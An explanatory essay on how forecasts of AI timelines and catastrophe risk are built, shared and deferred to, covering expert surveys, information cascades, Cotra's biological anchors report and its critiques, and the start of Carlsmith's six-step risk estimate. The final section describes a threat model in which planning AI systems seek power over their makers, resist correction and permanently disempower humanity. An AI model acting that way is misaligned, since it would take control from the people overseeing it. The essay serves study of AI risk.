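# How forecasts of AI timelines and AI risk are justified, shared and deferred to

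## Why AI forecasts raise the question of whom to trust

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. Forecasters usually express it as a probability distribution over years. That level is most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary widely. P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

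*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that expert forecasts of AGI shifted over about five years from the middle of the century towards the near term. Language models drafted most of the review's prose, and the researchers checked it. Officials, investors and laboratory leaders now have to plan using such forecasts. Few of them have the time or training to make their own, so most have to choose whose to rely on.

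### How to read a timeline

A median of 2040 means that the forecaster sees a 50 per cent chance that AI will reach the stated level by then. The median may not be the most likely year, and it doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. One person may see a 10 per cent chance of arrival by 2032 and a 90 per cent chance by 2055. Another may see a 10 per cent chance by 2028 and a 25 per cent chance that AGI comes after 2100 or never. Both can have a median of 2040 but would still disagree about how urgently to act and how far ahead to plan.

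Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked researchers by what year they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Among a group of the most cited authors in AI, the median answers were 2024, 2050 and 2070. The mean answer for the 50 per cent year was 2072, 22 years later than the median. Respondents could pick years only from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers raised the mean without moving the median.

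In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asked half of its participants to name years, as Müller and Bostrom had done, and asked the other half for the probability that machines would outperform people at every task within 10, 20 and 40 years. It then fitted a smooth curve to each of 1,714 answers and averaged the curves. The average gave a 50 per cent chance of such machines by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging call for judgement, so a date like 2047 depends partly on the analysts' choices.

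A p(doom) is a single probability, but people leave a lot out when they quote it. Some count only extinction, while others include a permanent loss of human control. Some mean only this century, and some assume that AGI arrives. Suppose a researcher thinks AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century and that, if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. Her overall figure is 8 per cent, but a colleague who agrees with her completely may quote 10 per cent, the figure that assumes AGI arrives.

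### Why events seldom settle the matter

Weather forecasters find out every day whether it rained. After a year, anyone can check whether rain fell on about 30 per cent of the days to which a forecaster gave a 30 per cent chance. This match between stated probabilities and how often events happen is called calibration, and measuring it takes many events. AGI will arrive at most once. The cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 10 per cent chance that a machine able to do most human professions would exist by 2024. No such machine appeared, but they had given that outcome a 90 per cent chance, so people learned little about their judgement. Estimates of p(doom) are even harder to check, since extinction would leave no one to check them and survival is compatible with any figure below 100 per cent.

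Feedback also comes late. Sarma and colleagues describe a pattern, based on a small set of past predictions, in which forecasters place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. Someone who forecasts this way can spend a whole career without seeing a forecast tested.

It is also unclear what would count as a correct forecast. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the date for a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while for the full automation of labour it was 2116. The two targets sound alike, and Sarma and colleagues take the 69-year gap as a sign of how sensitive the answers are to definition and wording. They also distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used, and when it affects the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major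 effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

Some forecasters predict AGI without defining it. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual *State of AI Report* with predictions for the next twelve months. He also publicly marks the previous year's list, and of the last ten predictions, two came true, five partly did and three failed. His 2026 list ends with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) objects in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich gives no definition of AGI, so it is unclear how anyone would mark the prediction. Lee contrasts this with an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which defines AGI as AI that surpasses the top tenth of experts across most non-physical work, at no more than five times what a person would cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts the experts' median at 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100.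 Different definitions may explain much of the gap between 2027 and 2050, but it is impossible to tell how much without Benaich's definition.

The people who build AI are not clearly the best at predicting it. They know the systems, but as Sarma and colleagues note, they have no track record on AGI, and people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. For shorter-range questions, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters, people selected for unusual accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated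 it. The experts could still be far off. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand published AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, which mathematicians have yet to validate fully.

This counts somewhat in favour of people close to the technology. But the evidence comes from one period of unusually fast progress, when anyone inclined to optimism would have scored well, whether or not their reasons were good. The questions also aren't independent tests, because the answers to most of them depended on the same series of model improvements.

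### What deferring means

When people cannot rank forecasters by their results, they rely on reputation. Deference means moving one's belief towards another person's because of who holds it, without assessing the reasons for it. Much of the argument about deference in AI forecasting has taken place on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The EA Forum's *Epistemic deference* uses a slightly wider definition, which also covers a person who has heard the other's reasons, finds them unpersuasive and changes her mind anyway.

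A commenter on Clarke's 2022 forum post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, pointed out that "deferring" can mean three different things. For example, someone's credence (the probability she assigns to a claim) that AGI will arrive by 2040 might be 90 per cent, while a person she respects gives 70 per cent.

- She may adopt his credence, and go down to 70 per cent.
- She may move towards it, say to 80 per cent.
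- She may treat it as evidence. He leans towards the claim, and if the two of them started from even odds and learned different things, his opinion is one more reason to believe it. She multiplies her odds of 9 to 1 by his of 7 to 3, gets 21 to 1, and goes *up* to about 95 per cent.

The same remark from an expert can thus lead her to raise or lower her own figure. The right response depends on whether he already knows what she knows. She should adopt his figure if he has considered all her evidence and more, but if he has seen none of it, she should treat his figure as new evidence to add to her own. People who say they "defer to" a forecaster on timelines rarely make clear which of these they have done.

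People also defer for different reasons. Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Deferring*, distinguishes epistemic deferring from deferring to authority. A person defers epistemically when she gives someone else's view more weight than her own because the other is better placed to know, as a patient may with a doctor. She defers to authority when she goes along with a view because of a social contract, such as when she puts up a fire alarm because her boss or the law tells her to, whatever she thinks of fire alarms. Deferring to authority lets large groups work together on a plan that not everyone believes in, and Cotton-Barratt thinks effective altruists are too reluctant to use it openly. He argues that without it they rely on social pressure to share beliefs, which coordinates people less well and does more damage to their thinking.

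It is easy to confuse acting on an authority's forecast with believing it, especially when the authority is a boss who often does know more. For example, the director of a research group might tell the staff to plan for AGI by 2030. An employee can do so while privately doubting the date, but after a year of such planning she may come to believe it. When she mentions it to a friend, the friend will take it for her own judgement. Cotton-Barratt describes this shift from operating assumption to belief, and adds that long chains of deferral make matters worse, because the people at the far end have little contact with whoever formed the view and may keep repeating it after that person has changed their mind. He is more comfortable with a community that openly defers to a single expert report or prediction market, since everyone can then see that it is deferring and to what.

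One remedy is for each person to keep track of two separate views. An independent impression, also called an inside view, is what someone believes based on the arguments and evidence they have assessed themselves. An all-things-considered view is what they believe after also giving weight to what others believe. According to EA Forum's *Independent impression*, the first term came out of an exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias, where a reader, Rolf Nelson, complained that there was no accepted name for people's opinions "before they factored in the opinions of the others". An independent impression can still draw on other people's arguments. A researcher who finds a colleague's argument sound may count the argument, but not the mere fact that the colleague believes the conclusion.

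The usual advice is to report your independent impression in discussion, labelled as such, but to act on your all-things-considered view. Someone whose own analysis points to 2060, but who knows that most specialists say 2035, can tell the group that her own analysis points to 2060 and still plan for something earlier. This gives the group information it would have lost if she had repeated the consensus. One argument for acting on the independent impression instead is that if everyone plans around the same date, no one prepares for the others.

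The line between impressions and beliefs is hard to keep in practice. Replying to an early version of the proposal in 2009, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether a fact he had recently looked up in an encyclopedia belonged to his impression or his belief. A commenter under Clarke's post raised a harder problem. When a respected person gives technical reasons for an AGI timeline, listeners may think they are weighing those reasons when they are actually swayed by the speaker's standing. The reasons they hear are also selective, because people seldom volunteer arguments against their own views.

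### Cascades and double counting

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) model what happens when people see one another's conclusions but not the evidence behind them. People in a queue decide in turn whether to adopt a practice, which is equally likely to be worth adopting or not. Each person sees what everyone ahead decided and also gets a private signal that is right with probability *p*, which is above one half.

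The first person follows her signal. The second infers her signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees, he does the same, and if it conflicts, he is indifferent and tosses a coin. Suppose both adopt. The third person then adopts even if his signal is against it, because the first adoption cancels out his signal and the second is further evidence in favor. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from his decision and is in the same position he was, as is everyone after. This is an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others hold it, so their agreement reflects the evidence of only a few. It happens here even though everyone reasons sensibly and no one wishes to conform.

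Cascades start quickly and are often wrong. If each person's private signal is right with probability *p*, the chance that no cascade has begun after an even number *n* of people is (*p* − *p*²) raised to the power *n*/2, which is below one in a thousand by the tenth person. The chance that a long queue ends in the correct cascade is *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]. When signals are right three times in four, this is 81 per cent, and adding more people does not improve it. If people could see all the earlier signals as well as the decisions, a long queue would almost certainly get the right answer.

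A leading expert can make this worse. When the best-informed person decides first, everyone copies her, so all their decisions reflect only her information. Suppose she is only slightly better informed than the others. Everyone from the third person on would be better off if she were instead slightly worse informed than they are, because the second person would then use his own judgement and the others could learn from his decision too.

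However, a cascade is based on so little evidence that a small amount of public information can break it. When *p* is three in four, an average of ten public signals per thousand people raises the chance of ending in the correct cascade from 81 to 98 per cent.

The model fits AI timelines imperfectly. It assumes people make yes-or-no choices, whereas a credence can fall anywhere on a continuum, and Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result that behaviour generally converges on the right answer when people can choose from a continuum. People who exchanged exact probabilities, and knew how each of them had arrived at theirs, could in principle work out the evidence behind them, but they often do not know how others arrived at their numbers. Clarke suspected that few of the people who quote a timeline had formed an independent impression, and that the views in circulation might all go back to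 "the same (e.g.) ten people". He set up a survey to find out whom people were deferring to, and in the meantime asked them to name their sources when they gave a date.

Agreement among forecasters can be much weaker evidence when they rely on the same sources. A newcomer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AGI arrives by 2035, which is odds of 1 to 9. Ten colleagues each tell her they expect it by then. She reckons that she is twice as likely to hear each opinion if the claim is true as if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 2. To update, she multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio of each independent piece of evidence. If all ten colleagues worked the matter out separately, she doubles her odds ten times, to 1,024 to 9, or about 99 per cent. If the ten are repeating two original sources, she should double her odds only twice, to 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent.

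She hears the same ten sentences in both cases, but she should be nearly certain in one and still think the claim more likely false than true in the other. Real cases usually fall in between, because a colleague who examines a source critically before repeating it adds some evidence of his own. If the ten opinions were equivalent to five independent ones, she would reach 78 per cent. She has to ask where the opinions came from to know which figure is right.

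*Epistemic deference*, an undated note, suggests choosing whom to trust by closely checking a random part of a person's argument, looking at their record in bets and predictions or their performance in other fields, or seeing whom other clever people defer to. For AI forecasts, the record is thin, and success in other fields may not carry over. When people copy each other's choice of expert, a few sources look like many independent ones. Checking part of the argument is more promising, but is possible only if the argument has been published. Philosophers also dispute when it is reasonable to trust an expert, and that dispute became heated over one pioneer of the field.

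Three questions apply to each case from 2019 to 2026 in which people relied on a forecast they could not yet test. The first is whether the forecaster published only a number, the reasoning behind it, or data and code that someone else could run. The second is who could check the forecast, and whether they had the skill, access and independence to do so. The third is who relied on it. An error does more harm when funders, researchers and officials have all borrowed the figure than when nobody has used it, and because they borrowed it, their agreement is little evidence that it is correct.

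## The biological anchors report: a published model and its errors, 2020 to 2026

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism that funds much of the work on AI safety, asked its senior researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra defined transformative AI as software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution, which she took to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, from 2 or 3 per cent a year to 20 or 30. Her 169-page draft became known as the biological anchors report because it used brains, childhoods and evolution to estimate how much computation AI would need. She published the model with the text, so anyone could change an assumption and see how the estimated date changed.

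### From brains to a date

Cotra asked when someone would be able to afford the computation needed to train an AI as capable as a person. She measured computation in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

Scott Alexander went through the calculation in *Biological Anchors* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. It starts with the brain's roughly 10¹⁵ synapses. Each fires about once a second and does perhaps one FLOP of work, which gives 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra assumed that engineers would do ten times worse than nature, so she used 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At about 10 FLOP per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), that means a network of 10¹⁵ parameters, compared with GPT-3's 10¹¹.

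How much computation such a network needs for training depends on how long it takes to get feedback on its performance. A slot machine player gets feedback within a second, while someone starting a company may wait ten years. Cotra called this wait the horizon and made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons. She added three estimates based on how much computation went into making a human being, without reference to the network.

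| Estimate | How Cotra reached it | FLOP to train | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, feedback within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Lifetime | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second over the 10⁹ seconds of growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Evolution | 10²⁰ animals at 10⁵ FLOP per second for 10¹⁶ seconds | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
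| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome, long horizon | 10³³ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90 per cent, and Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra kept the other 10 per cent for the possibility that all six estimates are far too low. The lifetime estimate gets little weight because it is barely above the compute already used to train GPT-3. The evolution estimate treats every animal as a nematode worm, on the grounds that other animals hardly change the total. The highest of the six estimates is 10¹⁷ times the lowest.

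In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to make training affordable. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1 per cent of a country's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. The model weighted and combined the six estimates, and gave a 10 per cent chance by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

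Strictly, these are probabilities that someone could afford the computation. Cotra thought the model would overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the very near term, because data or testing might delay it, and underestimate the chance of having it by 2075, because researchers would probably have found another route by then. She still treated the output as a rough central estimate. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that it had been close to her all-things-considered view, though her own probabilities "bounced around quite a lot" from day to day.

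A simplified example shows how much the forecast depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose AGI needs 10³³ FLOP and the largest training run so far used 10²³, a gap of ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Falling prices and rising spending, at roughly Cotra's rates, close about 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. If algorithms also become 30 per cent more efficient each year, that adds log₁₀ 1.3, or about 0.11, and the gap closes in 10 ÷ 0.41, or about 24 years. If their efficiency instead triples each year (a 200 per cent gain), that adds log₁₀ 3, or about 0.48, and the gap closes in about 13 years.

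An error in the estimate of how much computation AGI needs changes the forecast much less. If AGI needs ten times more computation than assumed, the first of these dates is only two and a half years later. Many readers laughed at the report's use of nematodes in that estimate, but an error in a modest-looking growth rate could move the date much further.

### Reasoning transparency

Open Philanthropy had a norm for reports like the biological anchors report, which its researcher Muehlhauser (2017) called reasoning transparency. The norm is meant to help readers judge how much an analysis should change their minds. Muehlhauser asked writers to open with a summary linked to the details, indicate which considerations matter most, and say how confident they are in each major claim and why. Their support might be a study they examined closely, one they skimmed, an expert opinion they cannot assess,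 or just an intuition. In a report on insomnia, he had introduced one claim with "Supposedly (I haven't checked)".

Muehlhauser did not want writers to document everything. He cited a review with 125 endnotes from the charity evaluator GiveWell as an extreme, and thought most analysts should spend less effort than that. Open Philanthropy's *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* also rejects the idea that the foundation should explain the reasoning behind every decision. Outsiders could therefore expect candour in the foundation's published analyses, but not a full account of why it made each grant.

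By this standard Cotra did well. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she invited criticism, shared the model's Python code and warned that many inputs "aren't pinned down well". She asked readers not to share the key graphics on social media, because the conclusions were not yet the foundation's institutional view. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component.

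Her main evidence there was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. They found that the amount fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years. She reasoned that researchers had been able to optimise directly for the image test, but that no one could yet do that for transformative AI. She said there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment and expected many readers to change it.

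Several people did object to it. A blogger known as nostalgebraist quoted Cotra's admission and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expected faster progress and argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for efficiency and price trends instead of ranges. In 2022, a reader of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* asked whether Cotra still assumed a doubling every 2.5 years, having heard that newer data pointed to one year.

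Testing the model did not always reveal the problem. In 2022 Alexander changed the weights, lowered the spending limit and economic growth, slowed the fall in prices and sped up algorithmic progress to the rate Hernandez and Brown had found. Some of these changes brought the date forward and others pushed it back, so their effects partly cancelled out and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Alexander concluded that the changes made little difference.

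### Does the method carry any information?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety whose own forecasting record is also in dispute, thought no choice of inputs could fix the report. In December 2021 he published a long essay, written as a fictional dialogue, arguing that biological estimates provide no information about when AGI will arrive. Alexander quotes it at length.

Yudkowsky gave the example of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the computing power of the brain, extrapolated the growth of hardware and predicted human-level AI by 2010. Computers reached that power in 2008, almost exactly when he expected, but human-level AI had not arrived by 2010. Cotra could answer that Moravec had left out the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky thought the mistake was more basic, because brains and machines use computation so differently that a figure for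 one can't be used to estimate a figure for the other. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, and no one concludes that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts.

He also doubted that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent the invention of new methods. Halving the computation needed every two to three years gives a roughly fiftyfold gain between 2006 and 2021. If algorithmic progress amounted only to that gain, someone using the techniques of 2006 could reproduce any achievement of 2021 with fifty times as much computing power, which he thought absurd. He expected AGI to come from methods no one yet knew. That could in principle take longer, but he thought new methods would on balance reduce the computation needed, and he therefore considered Cotra's dates too late.

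Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to Open Philanthropy, replied that new methods tend to appear once researchers have enough computing power to experiment with, so computation remains the best thing to track. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped Cotra with the report, compared hardware and software progress in chess. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about fifty times less computation than the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of computation more than a thousandfold. Hardware therefore mattered much more for reaching the 1995 standard of play, but software matters much more for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old programs cannot reach it on any realistic hardware. Measured progress in algorithms thus depends heavily on the level of performance chosen for the comparison, which in Cotra's estimate was that of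 a 2012 image classifier.

Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, replied within weeks. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky (2021) argued that the report estimates when one crude route to AI will become affordable, without assuming that AI will arrive by that route. By then, he argued, someone will probably have taken that route or found a cheaper one. He therefore valued the estimate as a soft upper bound on the arrival date rather than a precise forecast.

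The two men disagreed about whether the crude route would work. Yudkowsky suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, in which case being able to afford one would not bound AI timelines. Karnofsky thought that something close to it would probably work, given decades of further work on methods and training data.

Even if Karnofsky was right to treat the biological estimates as an upper bound, they do not show how much sooner AI might come. He gave transformative AI at least a 10 per cent chance by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and two in three by 2100, and had little sympathy for anyone who put it above 50 per cent by 2036. An upper bound cannot support that last judgement. Karnofsky acknowledged that most of his case against shorter timelines was the lack of strong arguments for them and a burden of proof on whoever proposed them. He knew people who had used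 the same report to reach medians of 15 years or less. A commenter added that the burden of proof reverses when a funder is deciding what to do, because one who plans for 2060 will have no time left to prepare if AI comes sooner.

### What the data showed

Cotra was the first to revise her forecast. In August 2022 she gave a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036, 50 per cent by 2040 and 60 per cent by 2050, which moved her median ten years earlier, to 2040. Her main reasons were that she had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative, thought short-horizon training was more likely to be enough, and had been surprised by how fast AI had progressed. A reader found it odd that the new probabilities rise by nearly 4 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by only 1 point a year over the following decade.

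In February 2026 Alexander returned to the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, relying on John Crox's 2025 assessment of a later model built on Cotra's, with figures from the research organisation Epoch AI. Cotra had been fairly close on spending and the price of computation, and her forecast of billion-dollar training runs by 2025 was far more accurate than the one superforecasters made two years later. She had not accounted for training runs getting longer. Her largest error was on algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30 per cent a year and Epoch put at about 200 per cent. Effective computation, which is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grew 10.7-fold a year, while she had expected 3.6-fold. On those figures, algorithms accounted for about three-quarters of her underestimate, measured in orders of magnitude.

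Alexander traces the error to measuring algorithmic progress against AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Christiano's chess comparison had pointed to the same problem in 2021. The biological estimates mattered much less. Keeping only the estimate for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out.

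The evidence that the growth rate was wrong is much stronger than the evidence that 2052 is wrong. Alexander could compare the rate with five years of data. AGI had not arrived when he wrote, so he could compare the date only with other forecasters' estimates at the time, which fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into the later model, it gave 2030, which Alexander says "matches the current vibes", but that match is weak evidence if current opinion is wrong.

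Different changes to the model can also lead to 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario AI 2027, recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet soon after it appeared, replacing each input with his own and getting a median of about 2030. He mainly disagreed about how much computation AGI needs, which he put much lower. Crox reached the same year by raising the growth rate. If AGI arrived in 2030, the date alone would not show which of them had correctly identified the model's mistake.

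A critic on the forum LessWrong replied to Alexander that the method was at fault, not just a single input. Breaking an unknown quantity into factors works when each guess is roughly right. Five guesses that are each off by a factor of two typically produce a combined error of less than a factor of five, because some are too high and others too low. The method fails when a guess has no connection to the thing it estimates, and averaging several such guesses does not help. The extreme estimates cancelled out, but this did not reassure the critic, who thought a process that had produced the nematode figure deserved little trust on the rest.

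The critic also disputed Alexander's claim that there had been no paradigm shift. Around 2024, developers began to get better answers by letting models compute for longer before replying, and the critic thought this explained much of the recent acceleration. As evidence, the critic said GPT-5 had used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the last. The GPT-5 estimate came from a language model's summary, so it is weak support. Another commenter replied that longer thinking soon becomes too expensive to change the overall trend. Alexander accepts that something changed in 2024 but thinks the change was too small to explain Cotra's error.

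### Whether the answer came first

Cotra's median was 32 years away when she published it. Yudkowsky found this suspicious because it fit a half-joking rule, named after the writer Charles Platt, that every forecast puts AI thirty years in the future. He thought the model had produced this conventional date even though its many adjustable inputs could be set to produce any other.

In 2022 Alexander noticed that four of the six estimates gave dates within twenty years of 2050, and that the forecasting site Metaculus also had a median of 2052. He pointed out that the Metaculus forecasters could have read Cotra's report, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation. A survey of 352 AI experts, done before the report existed, gave a median of 2062. Those experts could not have copied Cotra, although they and she may have absorbed the same conventional view.

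The evidence for Platt's rule is mixed. Matthew Barnett, who studies AI forecasts, fitted a trend line to past predictions, and it put a forecast made in 2020 more than 30 years ahead. When he dropped every prediction later than 2100, the median forecast was 25 years ahead, but he called that exclusion arbitrary. Formal modelling did not always give a mid-century date either. Open Philanthropy published another model in 2021 that used only rough priors about how long ambitious research projects take. Its median is later than 2100, according to a comparison by Epoch AI.

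One commenter thought the pressure was subtler than anyone deliberately choosing a number. The commenter argued that any bureaucracy can commission a long report and will somehow assign it to a person who sincerely reaches a conclusion that does not shock the bureaucracy. This is hard to test, because the person's sincerity would not count against the theory. Yudkowsky made a similar charge about Kokotajlo's use of the spreadsheet. He argued that if it could give 2030 or 2050 equally well, Kokotajlo should admit that he had started with an intuition and then looked for inputs to match. Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuitions, not the other way round, which counts somewhat against the charge. He agreed that people generally tend to fit models to what they already believe.

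Yudkowsky's objection is fair against anyone who cites the model as independent support for a date, but it is a weaker argument against publishing the model. Two people whose medians are 2030 and 2050 can compare their spreadsheets and find that they disagree about how much computation AGI needs. They could not have learned this from the dates alone.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill worries more generally that transparency pushes people to hide their real reasons and invent others for the public. Part of Cotra's reasoning did stay outside the model. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, she wrote that in treating the output as a central estimate she was "mentally running together a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations". But she disclosed this, so a reader who noticed the passage could tell that the spreadsheet did not contain everything behind the number.

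### Whether the report steered the money

Open Philanthropy probably controlled most of the money in AI safety, so an error in its view of timelines could have decided which research went ahead. In 2025 Yudkowsky publicly asked its staff and others what it had really believed before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He said it had promoted, and based its funding on, the view that AGI was more than thirty years away and that the chance of ruin was below 10 per cent. He also said its staff had told him that Cotra's report, and a later risk estimate by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, represented the views that would govern funding for MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He wanted to know whether anyone with shorter timelines and a higher risk estimate had controlled substantial funding or what the foundation promoted. Evidence that it tolerated dissent would not change his mind.

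People who knew the foundation from inside gave a different account. One said that many staff had median timelines under thirty years and put the risk above 10 per cent, and that most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk, where staff thought they could make more difference. The written record partly supports this. Muehlhauser quotes the foundation as seeing at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within twenty years, and calls this a key premise of its decision to prioritise AI risk.

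Yudkowsky had said in advance that such statements would not satisfy him. He argued that a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who announces a 10 per cent chance of trouble next week does harm, because passengers stop looking for the lifeboats. He also thought that grants made just in case AI came soon tended to produce papers that did more harm than good. One defender of the foundation called this a poor description of how its staff had thought.

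They were partly arguing about different things, since a foundation can base its grants on the chance that AI comes early while outsiders take 2052 to be its opinion. Cotra had written that her report was not the institutional view, but Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* on his blog Cold Takes, called it the forecast he found most informative. He later described the method as the biggest influence on his timelines apart from trust in other people. Readers could reasonably conclude that the foundation stood behind the number, and on that point Yudkowsky has the better case. The claim that the number steered grants is weaker, because it depends on what the grantmaking staff believed, and they say otherwise. Some of the relevant conversations were never public, and one participant recalled advisers close to the foundation who took short timelines seriously in 2018 but would say so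 only in confidence.

Yudkowsky also pointed to a contest in which Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. He said that all the money went to essays arguing for longer timelines or lower risk, and that the foundation later revised its own views in the opposite direction. If so, the judges rewarded the wrong direction, but we can't tell why from the results alone. The judges may have preferred comfortable conclusions, or the best-argued entries may have leaned that way. Yudkowsky suspected that the foundation had similarly let superforecasters know what kind of disagreement it wanted. The reply was that superforecasters expected much slower progress than the foundation did, so they could hardly have been flattering it. He answered that the foundation had wanted them to disagree in that direction. On that reading, both agreement and disagreement would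 count as signs of pressure, so we can't tell from the superforecasters' answers whether there was any.

### The cost of checking first

Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up AI research. According to Alexander, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Davidson published in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT was released. A cynic might suspect that the foundation had held back an argument for faster progress until such arguments were respectable.

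A colleague who did much of the engineering gave a more mundane explanation. The basic model and argument had existed in a spreadsheet since at least December 2021, and Davidson then spent a year adding features, answering feedback and testing whether the results held up. The report was essentially finished well before ChatGPT came out. Another person familiar with the foundation said that its large investigations usually took more than a year and ended with a slow round of expert review.

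For that year, outsiders who relied on the foundation's published work had only Cotra's model, which lacked the feedback Davidson had already worked out. Cotra had avoided such a delay by releasing a draft in 2020 and revising her dates in a personal post in 2022, but her provisional date of 2052 spread widely despite her requests. Davidson's year of checking also missed the most important error, which was that his model used nearly the same low rate of algorithmic progress as Cotra's.

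## Joe Carlsmith's risk estimate and its published reviews

Cotra's report was about when powerful AI might arrive. In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, released a draft report on how likely such AI was to lead to disaster. He broke the route to disaster into six steps and gave each a probability, so that critics could point to the step they doubted instead of disputing a single figure. Open Philanthropy then asked outsiders to review the draft in this way and published most of their reviews.

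### Six steps and a product

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some task that brings power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to predict what power over people would let them do. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He worries that, because power helps with almost any goal, a system with the wrong goal might try to gain power over its makers and resist correction.

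Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
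| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future could be | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to make an APS system that would not seek power under any circumstances. For the third step, though, a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets. He found it much harder to judge how difficult that would be, and thought testing would expose many faults before release. On the fourth step, he expected smaller accidents, known as warning shots, to prompt repairs before any accident caused a trillion dollars in damage. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but he thought damage on that scale was still a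 long way from losing control of the world.

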